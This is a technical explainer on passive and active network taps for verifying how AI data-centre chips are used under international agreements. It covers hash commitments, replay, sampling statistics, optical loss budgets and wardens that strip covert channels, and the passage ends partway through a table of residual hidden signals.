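# Active and passive network taps for verifying AI compute, and the trust each requires

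## What the taps must establish, and how the two kinds differ

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a data link so that a third party can examine it. Stock exchanges already use taps to timestamp trades. Since 2025, a small group of researchers has been working out how taps on the cables of AI data centres might let one party check what another party's AI chips are doing. They mostly have in mind an agreement between rival states, such as a rule that nobody deploys a model before it has passed agreed safety tests. Each state would want evidence that the other obeys, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its companies' code or its users' messages.

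A passive tap copies the signal and cannot change the traffic on the link. An active tap receives and retransmits the traffic, so it can also alter, delay, inject or block data. What either kind must deliver depends on how the parties check the record afterwards.

In the literature, the prover is the party that operates the data centre and declares how it uses its chips, and the verifier is the party that checks those declarations. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes the worst about both. He treats the prover as a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier as another such bloc that would use the inspection equipment to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data.

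### What the record has to show

A tap mainly helps show that a known data centre ran nothing undeclared. Its records also help an inspector check that the declared work produced the results the prover claims and that this work obeyed the rules. Hidden data centres are a separate problem, since nobody can tap a building they do not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats them separately, and proposes finding them through chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

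Traffic can reveal something about computation because a secret workload needs instructions and data to come in, and is of little use to the prover unless results get out. North-south traffic runs between a data centre and the outside world, and includes users' requests, the models' answers and administrators' logins. East-west traffic runs between machines inside the building, either to and from storage or among the AI chips, and there is vastly more of it. Cankaya (2026) argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that perfect capture of the north-south traffic would in theory make every other tap unnecessary, since all dealings between the prover and its chips have to cross that boundary.

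Perfect capture is a demanding requirement. A north-south tap makes it hard to get a secret workload's results out of the building, but it does not stop the workload from running, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) concede about their own design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. If the useful result is very small, such as a yes or no, a tap at the edge gives weak protection, and the verifier would also want evidence from inside the building.

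Traffic travels in packets, each with a payload and a header. The payload is the content, for instance a few words of a model's answer. The header holds what the network needs to deliver it, such as addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers. Headers complicate checking because the scheme depends on somebody being able to reproduce exactly what the tap captured, and operators do not normally keep old headers. The 2026 designs handle headers differently. In Cankaya's research note, the tap logs the headers along with fingerprints of the contents. Cankaya and colleagues fingerprint only the payloads, and their proposed Secure Gateway Device overwrites the free header fields, which a prover could otherwise use to send out hidden messages.

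### Commit first, challenge later

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. In the common SHA-256 standard, it is 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards, or to find different data that gives the same hash. So if the tap sends the verifier a hash of each stretch of traffic as it passes, the prover cannot later pass off different data as the original, and the verifier learns almost nothing about the content. The prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must produce the matching data in a closed facility that releases only a verdict.

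A verifier can still work out what some messages say by guessing their contents and comparing hashes. Chatbots often stream their answers one token (a word or a fragment of one) per message, and a model's vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 tokens. If the rest of each message is predictable, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities beforehand and look up each token as it is sent. Timestamps inside the messages would prevent this, but future message formats may leave them out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip hashing at Bitcoin-mining speed could crack runs of up to about seven tokens of plausible text within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over about a hundred messages.

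The paper also gives a worked example of a challenge. Suppose each hash covers 150 Ethernet frames (the packets of an ordinary data-centre network), each frame carries one token, and two users' prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. Hash *h*₁ then covers all of the 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the other, and hash *h*₂ covers the remaining 40. The prover keeps an index of which prompts, answers and token positions correspond to each hash. When the verifier challenges *h*₁, the prover uses the index to find both prompts, both answers and the token positions, and sends them to the closed facility. The facility runs the declared model on the prompts again, rebuilds the 150 frames, hashes them and compares the result with *h*₁.

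Running the declared computation again is called replay, and the scheme would be nearly worthless without it. A prover could secretly serve an undeclared model and archive every answer. The archive would match the hashes, because it contains the bytes that crossed the link. The deception is detectable only when the declared model is run on the same prompts and produces different answers. Replay is also the fragile part of the scheme. AI chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on how the work is batched, which can change the output, and even a small change in the output produces a different hash. Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay protocol outside their design and rely on other people's progress with it.

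If enough replays match and the verifier knows the cluster's total capacity, the verifier can also conclude that the chips were busy with declared work and had no time for anything else. Traffic at the edge does not reveal that capacity. If a prover's declarations account for only half of what its chips can do, it could have used the other half for undeclared work, and every hash would still match.

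Proposals differ on where the closed facility should be. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can see the other's data. In Cankaya's system overview, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's proposal, describes this as a sealed room that lets out one signed statement per audit, confirming that the exchange complied with the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the hash.

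How much traffic to include in each hash is a practical choice. With one hash per month, the verifier would store a single short string, but the facility would have to recompute a month of work to check it. With one hash per frame, each check would be tiny, but the hashes would take up an excessive amount of storage. For a cluster of 100,000 chips streaming at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hashing every frame would require 200 petabytes of hashes a year for the verifier and about 1,260 petabytes of archived output for the prover. The prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and longer hashing windows and ordinary compression would cut them by orders of magnitude.

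### How many challenges are enough

The verifier cannot replay everything. Doing so would take a second data centre as large as the one under inspection. Random sampling gets around this, and the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the fraction of records that the prover has misreported. One random challenge misses all of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier makes *k* independent challenges, every one of them misses with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

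1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false (*p* = 0.001) and the verifier checks *k* = 3,200 records, the chance of finding no false record is 0.999 to the power 3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches the prover roughly 96% of the time. *If you can't trust then verify* inverts the formula to give a rule of thumb: after *n* random checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the traffic is false. Three hundred clean checks lower the bound to 1%, and ten thousand lower it to 0.03%.

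The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. This is usually an advantage, because the verifier's workload does not grow with the cluster, but a fixed fraction of traffic represents more chips in a larger cluster. In the 100,000-chip example, the cluster produces 200 million tokens a second, so a thousandth of its traffic is 200,000 tokens a second, the full output of a hundred chips. To detect a secret operation of ten chips, the verifier would have to look for *p* = 0.0001. The same 3,200 challenges would detect that only about 27% of the time, and keeping the 96% detection rate would take about 32,000 challenges.

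The formula also assumes that the verifier chooses at random and that the prover does not learn the choice before committing to its data. Replay must recognise every false record it checks; if it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many challenges. Most importantly, every relevant message must be in the record. Because *p* is a fraction of what the tap recorded, a message sent over an untapped cable or by a hidden radio transmitter cannot be sampled, however large *k* is. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) therefore treats interception of all or almost all communication as a condition for taps to work. To ensure this coverage, the verifier depends on guards, cameras and cable inspections.

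### Why a good chance of detection may be enough

Even under ideal conditions a 4% chance of escape remains, and a determined state might seem likely to take it. The designs answer this with an assumption about motive. Cankaya's system overview takes it from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who described what they called a covert adversary: a party that is willing to cheat, but only if it can expect to go unnoticed. Such a party is deterred when

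chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

The penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain when the chance of detection is 96%, but more than three and a half times as large when it is 27%. Assuming that the attacker wants to stay covert also helps the defender. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying methods until one works, whereas a covert one loses the first time it is caught, so several imperfect checks together are more likely to stop it than any one alone.

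How far to rely on this is partly a political question. Engineers can raise the chance of detection, but the penalty for getting caught depends on how the other parties to the agreement would respond. If a government believes that a secret training run would give it a decisive lead, the gain may outweigh any penalty. Cankaya also points out that a prover may rehearse its attack on a replica of the equipment until it works reliably, or pass off a failed check as a malfunction. He also asks how much covert activity would be consequential. Without an answer, the verifier can't know what *p* it needs to detect, so the 0.1% in the standard example should be read as an illustration and not as a safety threshold.

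### Where the proposal came from

Proposals to use network equipment for verification first aimed to restrict traffic and only later to record it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses capping the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips, which would not require the verifier to see any code. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but it would be too slow for the gradients (the corrections to a model's weights) that chips exchange when they train a model together.

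Two reports from July 2025 then proposed recording the traffic. Baker and colleagues made network taps one of six layers of verification. Their taps log only random samples of the data itself, because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Chips that both sides have secured then compare the samples with the declared workload. Baker and colleagues say that a key step of that comparison, confirming that the cluster ran only the declared code, is an unsolved problem. Harack and colleagues proposed hash commitments over all the traffic, with checking done in the neutral data centre. Cankaya and colleagues call this arrangement "digital perimeters".

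In Baker and colleagues' version, both sides come to trust the tap by agreeing on an open design, scanning the devices and taking a random few apart. The 2026 designs try to do without any chip that both sides must trust, which makes it matter a great deal whether a tap can alter the traffic or only read it. Cankaya wrote or led most of these later texts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is sound. The Secure Gateway Device design had been run only as a software simulation when its paper appeared.

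### Passive and active

Vendors of network equipment sort taps by other criteria. They often use "active" to mean only that the device needs electricity, and even then they are not consistent. Cankaya's list of commercial products includes the Neox PacketRaven, a tap built around an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture). An FPGA needs power, yet the product's selling points include "passive capture".

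Confusion about active and passive taps comes from conflating three properties: whether the device needs power, whether it sits in the link, and whether it can change the traffic. Whether a tap sits in the link can be ambiguous. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre between two outputs, sits in the link in the sense that a technician has to cut it into the fibre. But the light passes straight through without being received and retransmitted. The distinction that matters for verification is whether live traffic passes through electronics on its way to the intended receiver.

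| Device | Needs power | Live traffic passes through its electronics | Can change the traffic | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter alone | No | No | No, though it dims the light | Passive |
| Splitter feeding a powered hash processor, with an isolator to block returning light | Yes | No | No | Passive |
| Retimer (signal regenerator) in a copper cable, modified to copy out the bits | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if its design forwards every bit unchanged | Active |
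| Active warden, which rewrites headers and re-times packets to remove hidden signals | Yes | Yes | Yes, on purpose | Active |

The devices in the two middle rows are the ones most often mislabeled. A hash processor on the side branch of a splitter is part of a passive tap, even if it is a powerful computer, because nothing it does can reach the live link. If the verifier supplied it, the prover still has good reason to monitor what it sends out. The copper retimer counts as active even if it only passes bits along unchanged, because altered firmware or a hidden circuit could make it drop or rewrite them, and two parties who distrust each other have to classify a device by what it can do.

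## How a passive tap reads a link, and where it cannot

An optical link carries data as rapid changes in the brightness of a laser. An optical splitter in the fibre sends most of the light along the live leg to the intended receiver, and a small share along the monitor leg to the monitoring equipment. According to the Fiber Optic Association's guide *How To Tap Fiber Optic Cables*, anyone can buy such splitters, and a typical tap passes 90 to 95% of the light.

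Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes two common types of splitter. The first is two strands of glass fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other. The second is a glass chip with etched light paths. Neither has transistors or firmware, and both are fairly easy to inspect because glass is transparent. The link keeps working even if all the equipment on the monitor leg loses power.

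Each splitter copies one direction of traffic on one fibre, so fast links can need many splitters. One common standard, 400GBASE-DR4, carries 400 gigabits a second over up to 500 metres. It uses eight parallel fibres, four in each direction, as Siemon's *Optimizing New Short-Reach Singlemode Deployments* shows. A complete tap therefore needs eight splitters, and the monitoring equipment has to recombine the data from each set of four fibres. Cankaya's research note lists this among the unsolved engineering questions.

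### From light to hash

After the glass optics, the monitor leg consists of ordinary digital equipment. A photodiode turns the light into an electric current, and an amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage. Modern links use four brightness levels, a scheme called PAM4, so each pulse carries two bits. A signal processor cleans up the distorted waveform and identifies the level of each pulse. An error-correcting code then repairs the remaining mistakes. Only then can the tap find the packet boundaries, hash the contents and add a timestamp.

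The repair step matters more for verification than for ordinary network monitoring. A packet analyser still works if an occasional packet is damaged, but a single uncorrected bit would make an honest prover's archive fail to match the hash.

Hashing at this speed is fairly easy. Cankaya estimates that twelve parallel hashing circuits could keep up with a 400-gigabit link using about 13% of a mid-range FPGA. Finding the packet boundaries would take another 5 to 10%. The receiver's signal processor is much more complex, and inspectors would find it the hardest part of a passive tap to check.

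### Does the tap only read?

A splitter also works in reverse, so a laser shone into the monitor port sends some light back into the link. *Secure Optical Network Tap* (Fung, Desdier and Petkevich, 2018), a patent application from the tap maker Ixia, gives this as the reason for the invention. It explains that all the ports of an ordinary tap are bidirectional, so a wrongly connected cable or a malicious user could send data into the monitored network.

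The path of light injected into the monitor port depends on the splitter's geometry. RP Photonics' encyclopedia article *Fiber Couplers* explains that in the components used as splitters, almost no light that enters on one side comes back out on the same side. The monitor port and the live output are on the same side. Precision OT's *Test Access Point Datasheet* gives a directivity of at least 55 decibels for its single-mode taps, which means that no more than about three millionths of the injected light leaks across to the live output. The rest goes backwards, and in a splitter that diverts 10% of the light, about a tenth of the light entering the monitor port travels towards the sender.

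On a link with a separate fibre for each direction, light injected from the monitoring equipment reaches the sender's laser, which has no detector for incoming data. Forging packets this way would be very hard, but disturbing the laser would be easier. Single-mode transceivers tolerate returning light poorly, especially the low-cost ones in short links, according to Fluke Networks' *Short-Reach Single-Mode Data Center Applications Put Reflectance on the Radar* (2025). A detector hidden near the sender could also use the light to receive messages from the monitoring equipment. On a fibre that carries both directions, the sender's end also has a receiver, so injected data could pass for real traffic.

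An optical isolator lets light pass in only one direction. Placed on the monitor leg, between the splitter and the monitoring equipment, it blocks most of the light injected back toward the sender. A typical product is MKS's *Fiber Optic Isolator, Standard, 40 dB, 1550 nm, Fiber Pigtails, FC/APC*. At best, it cuts returning light by more than 40 decibels, to less than a ten-thousandth of its original power, and it weakens forward light by up to 0.5 decibels. Since the splitter also reduces returning light tenfold, less than one part in 100,000 of the injected light would reach the sender.

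Some vendors build this protection into the tap. Keysight's *Flex Tap™ Secure+* and the tap in the *DiodeTAP Datasheet* (2017) both weaken light entering through the monitor ports by more than 35 decibels. All these ratings apply to the wavelengths the part was designed for. The MKS isolator is designed for 1,550 nanometres, but the single-mode links in this section use about 1,310. The parties would need to test the finished assembly at any wavelength a hostile laser might use before calling the tap read-only.

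### How much light the live link can spare

The live link loses whatever light the splitter diverts. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. A loss of 3 dB halves the light and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it, and successive losses simply add up. For a splitter output that receives a given fraction of the light,

loss in dB = −10 log₁₀(fraction passed).

A 90/10 splitter reduces the signal by −10 log₁₀(0.90) = 0.46 dB on the live leg and 10 dB on the monitor leg. For a 95/5 splitter, the losses are 0.22 dB and 13 dB. Real splitters lose slightly more. Cankaya allows up to 0.2 dB for imperfections in the glass and 0.05 dB for each of the two splices, so the live leg's total loss is up to 0.76 dB with a 90/10 splitter and 0.52 dB with a 95/5 splitter.

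The Ethernet standard limits how much light a link may lose between transmitter and receiver. Fluke Networks puts the limit at 3.0 dB for a 400GBASE-DR4 link with four good connectors. If those connectors reflect more light (−40 dB instead of −50 dB), the limit falls to 2.7 dB. For 400-gigabit multimode links, which use cheaper lasers and a wider fibre core, the limit is only 1.8 dB.

The cabling uses up part of that allowance. With Cankaya's figures of 0.35 dB per connector and 0.4 dB per kilometre of single-mode fibre, a 500-metre link with four connectors loses 1.6 dB before a tap is added. A link that runs through two patch panels normally has four connectors, while a direct cable has two. The table below subtracts the cabling loss and then the tap loss from the standard's limit. The multimode rows assume 100 metres of fibre at 3 dB per kilometre.

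| Link | Limit (dB) | Left without a tap (dB) | Left with 95/5 (dB) | Left with 90/10 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode, two connectors | 3.0 | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Single-mode, four connectors | 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Single-mode, four connectors that reflect more light | 2.7 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Multimode, two connectors | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Multimode, four connectors | 1.8 | 0.10 | −0.42 | −0.66 |

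Cankaya calls a tap feasible if at least 1.5 dB is left over, marginal between 0.5 and 1.5 dB, and infeasible below that. Among single-mode links, only the 95/5 splitter on a link with two connectors reaches 1.5 dB, so his summary is too optimistic in saying that these links can take either splitter with either kind of cabling. A link with four connectors can't reach 1.5 dB with any splitter, however short the fibre. The connectors leave 1.6 dB and the two splices use 0.1 dB of that, so any light the splitter diverts takes the link below the threshold.

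The multimode result is also worse than in his summary, which calls a 95/5 splitter feasible with direct cabling. At 100 metres only 0.28 dB is left, and the link would have to be about 25 metres or shorter to reach even the marginal range.

Single-mode links may still be tappable, since every positive number in the table complies with the standard and the 1.5 dB cushion is Cankaya's own requirement. The cushion allows for lasers fading with age and connectors collecting dirt. Fluke Networks advises designers of links with four connectors to plan for 2.7 dB from the start, even if the connectors are good enough for 3.0 dB on the day of installation.

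Off-the-shelf taps may not fit within these limits. Precision OT rates its single-mode 90/10 tap at up to 1.2 dB of loss on the live leg, which would leave 0.2 dB on a 500-metre link with four connectors. Keysight's tap with blocked monitor ports splits the light evenly and adds 3.7 dB of loss to the live link, more than the whole allowance. A verifier who wants an isolator on a DR4 link would probably have to combine it with a separate, more uneven splitter.

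Longer-range transceivers could tolerate the signal loss a tap adds. Fluke Networks puts the loss allowance for 10-kilometre single-mode links at 6.3 dB. A 500-metre link with four connectors and a 90/10 tap would have about 3.9 dB of that left. However, the operator would have to replace existing equipment with more expensive lasers.

### What half a decibel might do to a large cluster

A tap may do harm even when the standard is met, because a large AI cluster has many thousands of links and some of them are already weak. *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters*, by John, He and colleagues, warns that a single link failure can delay a training job when many chips have to communicate.

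Cankaya draws on one of their charts, which shows the lowest power that modules of one type received over a day. The values vary widely, and some fall below −8 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or about 0.16 milliwatts. He concludes that an extra 0.5 dB of loss would measurably raise the failure rate across the fleet, because the weakest links would fail. He infers this from links in normal operation and does not estimate how many more would fail. The inference seems plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how many links are within 0.5 dB of failing, which a pilot installation would have to measure.

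He proposes a 95/5 splitter as the remedy, but switching from 90/10 to 95/5 saves only roughly a quarter of a decibel. The 0.5 dB he attributes to a 90/10 tap covers only the light that the splitter diverts. With splices and imperfections in the glass included, the 95/5 tap also loses about 0.5 dB.

The damage from a weak link also depends on the network. Many interruptions are brief "flaps", in which a link goes down and comes back. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* attributes flaps to changes in optical power, for instance when dust drifts through the light path of a pluggable module. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a network used to train OpenAI's models, which spreads each chip's traffic over several parallel sets of switches.

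Its engineers treat flaps between switches as a low-priority repair. When one faulty module on a switch took down four links in quick succession, throughput dropped by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. The network can't tolerate a flap in the transceiver of a server's network card, however, because that cuts off all the card's connections at once. On such a network, half a decibel of tap loss is a much smaller risk between two switches than between a server and its first switch. Newer optics may also leave fewer weak links. According to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), Meta found that optics built into the same package as the chip ran about five times longer between link failures than pluggable modules.

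### Too little light on the monitor leg

A splitter that diverts less light from the link gives the verifier a weaker signal. The monitor leg gets 10 dB less light than the sender transmits with a 90/10 splitter, and 13 dB less with a 95/5 splitter. Splices and imperfections in the glass take up to 0.3 dB more, and an isolator about 0.5 dB. Cankaya puts the typical output of a DR4 transmitter at 0 to +3 dBm per fibre. With these losses, the monitoring receiver would get between −10.8 and −7.8 dBm with a 90/10 splitter, and between −13.8 and −10.8 dBm with a 95/5 splitter.

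A receiver's sensitivity is the weakest signal it can read with few enough errors for the error-correcting code to repair. It depends on the symbol rate, measured in gigabaud (billions of pulses a second). Each fibre of a 400-gigabit DR4 link runs at a little over 50 gigabaud, and the coming generation of 1.6-terabit links will run at about 112. Cankaya cites Chen and colleagues (2024) for a sensitivity of −9.7 dBm at 56 gigabaud, and Declercq and colleagues (2025) for −4.8 dBm at 112 gigabaud, the best result he found at that speed. Both groups used ordinary photodiodes. Avalanche photodiodes, which multiply the current inside the detector, can read weaker signals. A commercial long-range 400-gigabit transceiver that uses them reaches −12.1 dBm.

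The margins below are the available light minus these sensitivities. Each range runs from a weak transmitter to a strong one, and a negative margin means there is too little light.

| Monitoring receiver | Sensitivity (dBm) | Margin with 90/10 (dB) | Margin with 95/5 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photodiode, 56 gigabaud | −9.7 | −1.1 to +1.9 | −4.1 to −1.1 |
| Avalanche photodiode, about 53 gigabaud | −12.1 | +1.3 to +4.3 | −1.7 to +1.3 |
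| Ordinary photodiode, 112 gigabaud | −4.8 | −6.0 to −3.0 | −9.0 to −6.0 |

A passive tap divides the light between the live link and the monitor, so giving more to one leaves less for the other. Only the combination of a 95/5 splitter and two connectors gave the live link a comfortable margin, and it leaves an ordinary photodiode without enough light even when the transmitter is strong. An avalanche photodiode would work on only some of those links. Diverting more light to the monitor does not solve the problem, because an 80/20 splitter would give the monitor leg 3 dB more than a 90/10 splitter but would cost the live link about 1.3 dB.

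An optical amplifier on the monitor leg could make up the difference, and Cankaya considers one practically unavoidable at 112 gigabaud. But amplifiers add noise, and he says it is an open question whether the amplified signal would be clean enough to read.

Simplifying the receiver would make the shortage worse. The good result at 56 gigabaud relies on circuits that correct the distorted waveform. Cankaya cites Okamoto and colleagues for a sensitivity of about −6 dBm without those circuits, which is too poor even with a 90/10 splitter and a strong transmitter. So a verifier can't avoid the hard-to-inspect signal processing by building a simpler receiver.

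### Links that resist passive tapping

Multimode fibre has problems on both legs. The live link has almost no light to spare, and Cankaya knows of no amplifier that works for fast PAM4 signals at 850 nanometres, the wavelength these links use. The practical fix is to replace the transceivers and fibre with single-mode versions at one level of the network. New data centres are already moving towards single-mode links, so the problem may become less common as operators replace older equipment.

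Google's links are single-mode but difficult to tap for other reasons. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google sends both directions of traffic through a single fibre, with circulators separating incoming from outgoing light at each end. The light also passes through an optical switch, which steers it with tiny mirrors and can weaken it by up to 2 dB. The paper calls the link's loss allowance "a very precious commodity", and a tap's loss would have to fit within what remains of it. A tap's reflections would also do more harm than on an ordinary link, because reflected light enters a receiver.

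Cankaya adds that a tap on such a fibre needs its own circulators to separate the two directions, which would lose more light. He may be too pessimistic here, since the directional splitters that RP Photonics describes already send the two directions out on opposite sides, and Precision OT sells taps for single-fibre links. The shortage of light is still a problem, and it matters because one of Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 AI chips, enough to train a leading model without any chip-to-chip traffic leaving the pod.

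An optical splitter cannot tap a copper cable, and no equally simple electrical part exists for the fastest copper links. At 224 gigabits a second per lane, a copper channel can weaken the signal by up to 45 dB, to about 1/30,000 of its original power, so any tap has to reconstruct the bits electronically. Copper links are common inside racks, where they connect AI chips over a few metres.

Cankaya considers two ways to copy their traffic, and both depend on the companies that make the chips:

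- **Inside the switch.** The switch chip already handles the traffic as clean bits, so its manufacturer could add a circuit that copies a sample to a monitoring port. This would add no delay to the live traffic and take up little space on the chip. But it requires new silicon, and nobody outside the company can modify a proprietary design.
- **Inside a retimer.** The manufacturer of a retimer in the cable would have to add an output for the reconstructed bits, which standard products lack. Current models also delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, and Cankaya expects more at 224 gigabits.

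He estimates that it would take at least a year before either could go into production. Both would be active taps, so a verifier would have to trust the manufacturer that the tap copies everything it is supposed to, and a prover would have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a way to interfere.

### What a passive tap leaves in the traffic

Even on a link with plenty of light, anything the sender hides in the traffic still reaches the receiver. Cankaya identifies three places where hashing and replay would still allow such signals.

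The simplest covert channel is packet timing. A sender can encode a message in the gaps between packets while the packets' contents stay as declared. The tap can record when each packet passed, but replaying the computation reproduces only the contents, so the verifier has no expected times to compare with the recorded ones.

The light can also carry information that the monitoring receiver ignores, for example in its polarisation or at an extra wavelength. According to RP Photonics, the share of light that crosses from one fibre to the other in a splitter changes with wavelength and often with polarisation. A splitter that diverts 10% at 1,310 nanometres might divert almost nothing at another wavelength, so a hidden signal could continue down the live leg while barely reaching the monitor leg.

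Free header fields are harder to handle because some of them must be unpredictable. For instance, the starting sequence number of an internet connection must look random so that attackers can't guess it. Even if a tap logs the number, the verifier can't tell whether the prover's software drew it at random or chose it to encode part of a hidden message. Removing the message requires replacing the number before it reaches the receiver, and a passive optical tap can't alter traffic.

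## What an active tap changes, and what hidden signalling remains

An active tap can replace such a number because every packet passes through its electronics on the way to the receiver. The Secure Gateway Device contains an active warden, which is a tap that uses this ability to remove hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues would place the device at the edge of the data centre, just behind the gateway that decrypts incoming internet traffic, so that it handles readable packets in both directions.

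The recipient of a hidden message would be on the prover's own staff. The prover controls everything outside the warden, so its staff could watch the traffic as it leaves the device, before the internet adds any noise. The warden therefore has to remove any hidden signal completely.

### What the warden does to each packet

The warden receives the light, converts it to bits and sends those bits out again with its own laser. This removes anything the sender hid in the polarisation or at an extra wavelength. The verifier doesn't need to know which method the sender used, because only the bits get through.

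The warden then removes information hidden in the timing of packets. Cankaya cites a 2014 paper by Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon that puts the most a sender could hide this way at 81,913 bits a second, or one bit per packet, on a one-gigabit link carrying full-sized packets. The warden holds all the packets that arrive within a short window, for instance 10 milliseconds, then sends them out back to back at the link's full speed, which removes the gaps that carried the message.

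The warden next sets to zero any header bytes that do nothing, such as the padding that brings a short packet up to the minimum length. Other header fields have to stay unpredictable for security, and the warden overwrites these with random numbers that the prover and the verifier generate jointly, so that neither can choose them.

One of these fields, the port number, can carry almost 15 bits per connection, because the machine that opens the connection picks a temporary port, typically from 28,232 values. Even one bit per connection adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

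When the warden replaces a port number, it stores the original in a table with an entry for each connection. Otherwise, the reply would go to a port where no program is listening, and the connection would break. When a reply arrives, the warden looks up the original port, restores it and forwards the packet. It also checks that the replying machine used the expected port.

TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, needs more work because it numbers the bytes it sends. Suppose a sender starts numbering at 1,000 and the warden changes this to 5,000. The warden then has to add 4,000 to the sequence number of every packet from that sender and subtract 4,000 from every acknowledgement that comes back.

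Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each connection takes up about 200 bytes in the table, and they expect about a thousand connections at a time. The actual number of connections may be much higher. Their example cluster of 100,000 chips produces 200 million tokens a second, so if each answer grows by one token every 30 milliseconds, the cluster is writing six million answers at once. With a separate connection for each answer, the table would take up 1.2 gigabytes. It might still be small if the operator configures its gateways to send many answers over one connection. Cankaya and colleagues suggest dividing the tables among many smaller software devices, perhaps one for each pod of several thousand chips.

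### Earlier wardens

The name comes from a thought experiment that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1984. Two prisoners may exchange messages only if the warden can read them, so they look for a way to hide an escape plan in innocent-looking messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the problem came from arms control, where Simmons first thought of the hidden channel as a way to cheat in treaty verification, including schemes for a nuclear test ban. In those schemes, one party sends authenticated messages, and the party hosting the channel decrypts them to confirm that they contain only what was agreed.

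Simmons showed mathematically, without building a device, that this check is not enough. If two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same text, the sender can convey a hidden bit by choosing between them, and the host will find nothing wrong with the text. Hashing and replay leave the same kind of gap when they confirm a packet's contents but not its header or timing. Desmedt, who also had treaties in mind, responded in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* with an authentication system that provably gives the sender no such choice.

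Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) report in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* that nobody published a working warden for almost two decades. They built one as part of a network firewall. Their guiding idea was "minimal requisite fidelity", meaning that the warden preserves as much of a signal as its users need and destroys the rest. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a project based on the same idea, in which all of a network's traffic passes through wardens.

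Fisk and colleagues also distinguished network headers from pictures. A written specification defines what each header field means, so a warden can tell which values are free to vary and eliminate some hidden channels entirely. Pictures have no such specification, so the warden can only add noise to them, and has to stop before people notice. A chatbot's answer is more like a picture, because no specification determines which words it should contain.

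*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) describes a warden built on a programmable network switch. Its defences added 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay in the switch, with simple header rewriting among the fastest and the timing defence the slowest. The switch handled nearly the full 100 gigabits a second on each port and could track 200,000 connections. The warden eliminated the hidden messages in packet identifiers, sequence numbers and acknowledgements. It also cut the share of bits an attacker could read correctly from packet timing from nearly 100% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

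Cankaya and colleagues cite NetWarden, a system built by Xing and colleagues, as evidence that wardens can run at 100 gigabits a second. That is true for header rewriting, but NetWarden's timing defence sent packets through a separate server that could handle only 4.5 gigabits a second. That was enough for NetWarden because its switch sent only suspicious connections to the server, but the Secure Gateway Device would have to buffer all traffic.

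Faster buffering seems achievable. Packet-capture software caused the bottleneck in NetWarden, and 10 milliseconds of traffic at 100 gigabits a second needs only 125 megabytes of memory. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a re-timing method from 2025 and Google's Espresso network, where a single server processes 37 gigabits a second. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, so it tested the design's logic but not its speed.

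Treating all traffic alike avoids the need to recognise hidden messages. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detectors do not work reliably across different applications and kinds of hidden signal.

Cankaya and colleagues found that every earlier implementation relied on a trusted party to run the warden. NetWarden, for example, protects a company from a hacked server in its own rack, so the company has no reason to suspect the switch that runs it. Rival states can't share a warden that requires this trust, because whoever controls it chooses the replacement numbers and could use them to send hidden messages of its own.

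### What can still get out

The table lists the hidden signals that could survive the warden's basic treatment. Cankaya and colleagues give the estimates for packet counts, wording and failures. For packet order, they say only that the capacity could be very high. The table's ceiling for packet order follows from their assumptions about packet size and link speed.

| Hidden signal | Estimated capacity | Bits per second | Main countermeasure |
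|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in a 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window | About 1,900 per 100-gigabit link | Send a fixed number from each connection |
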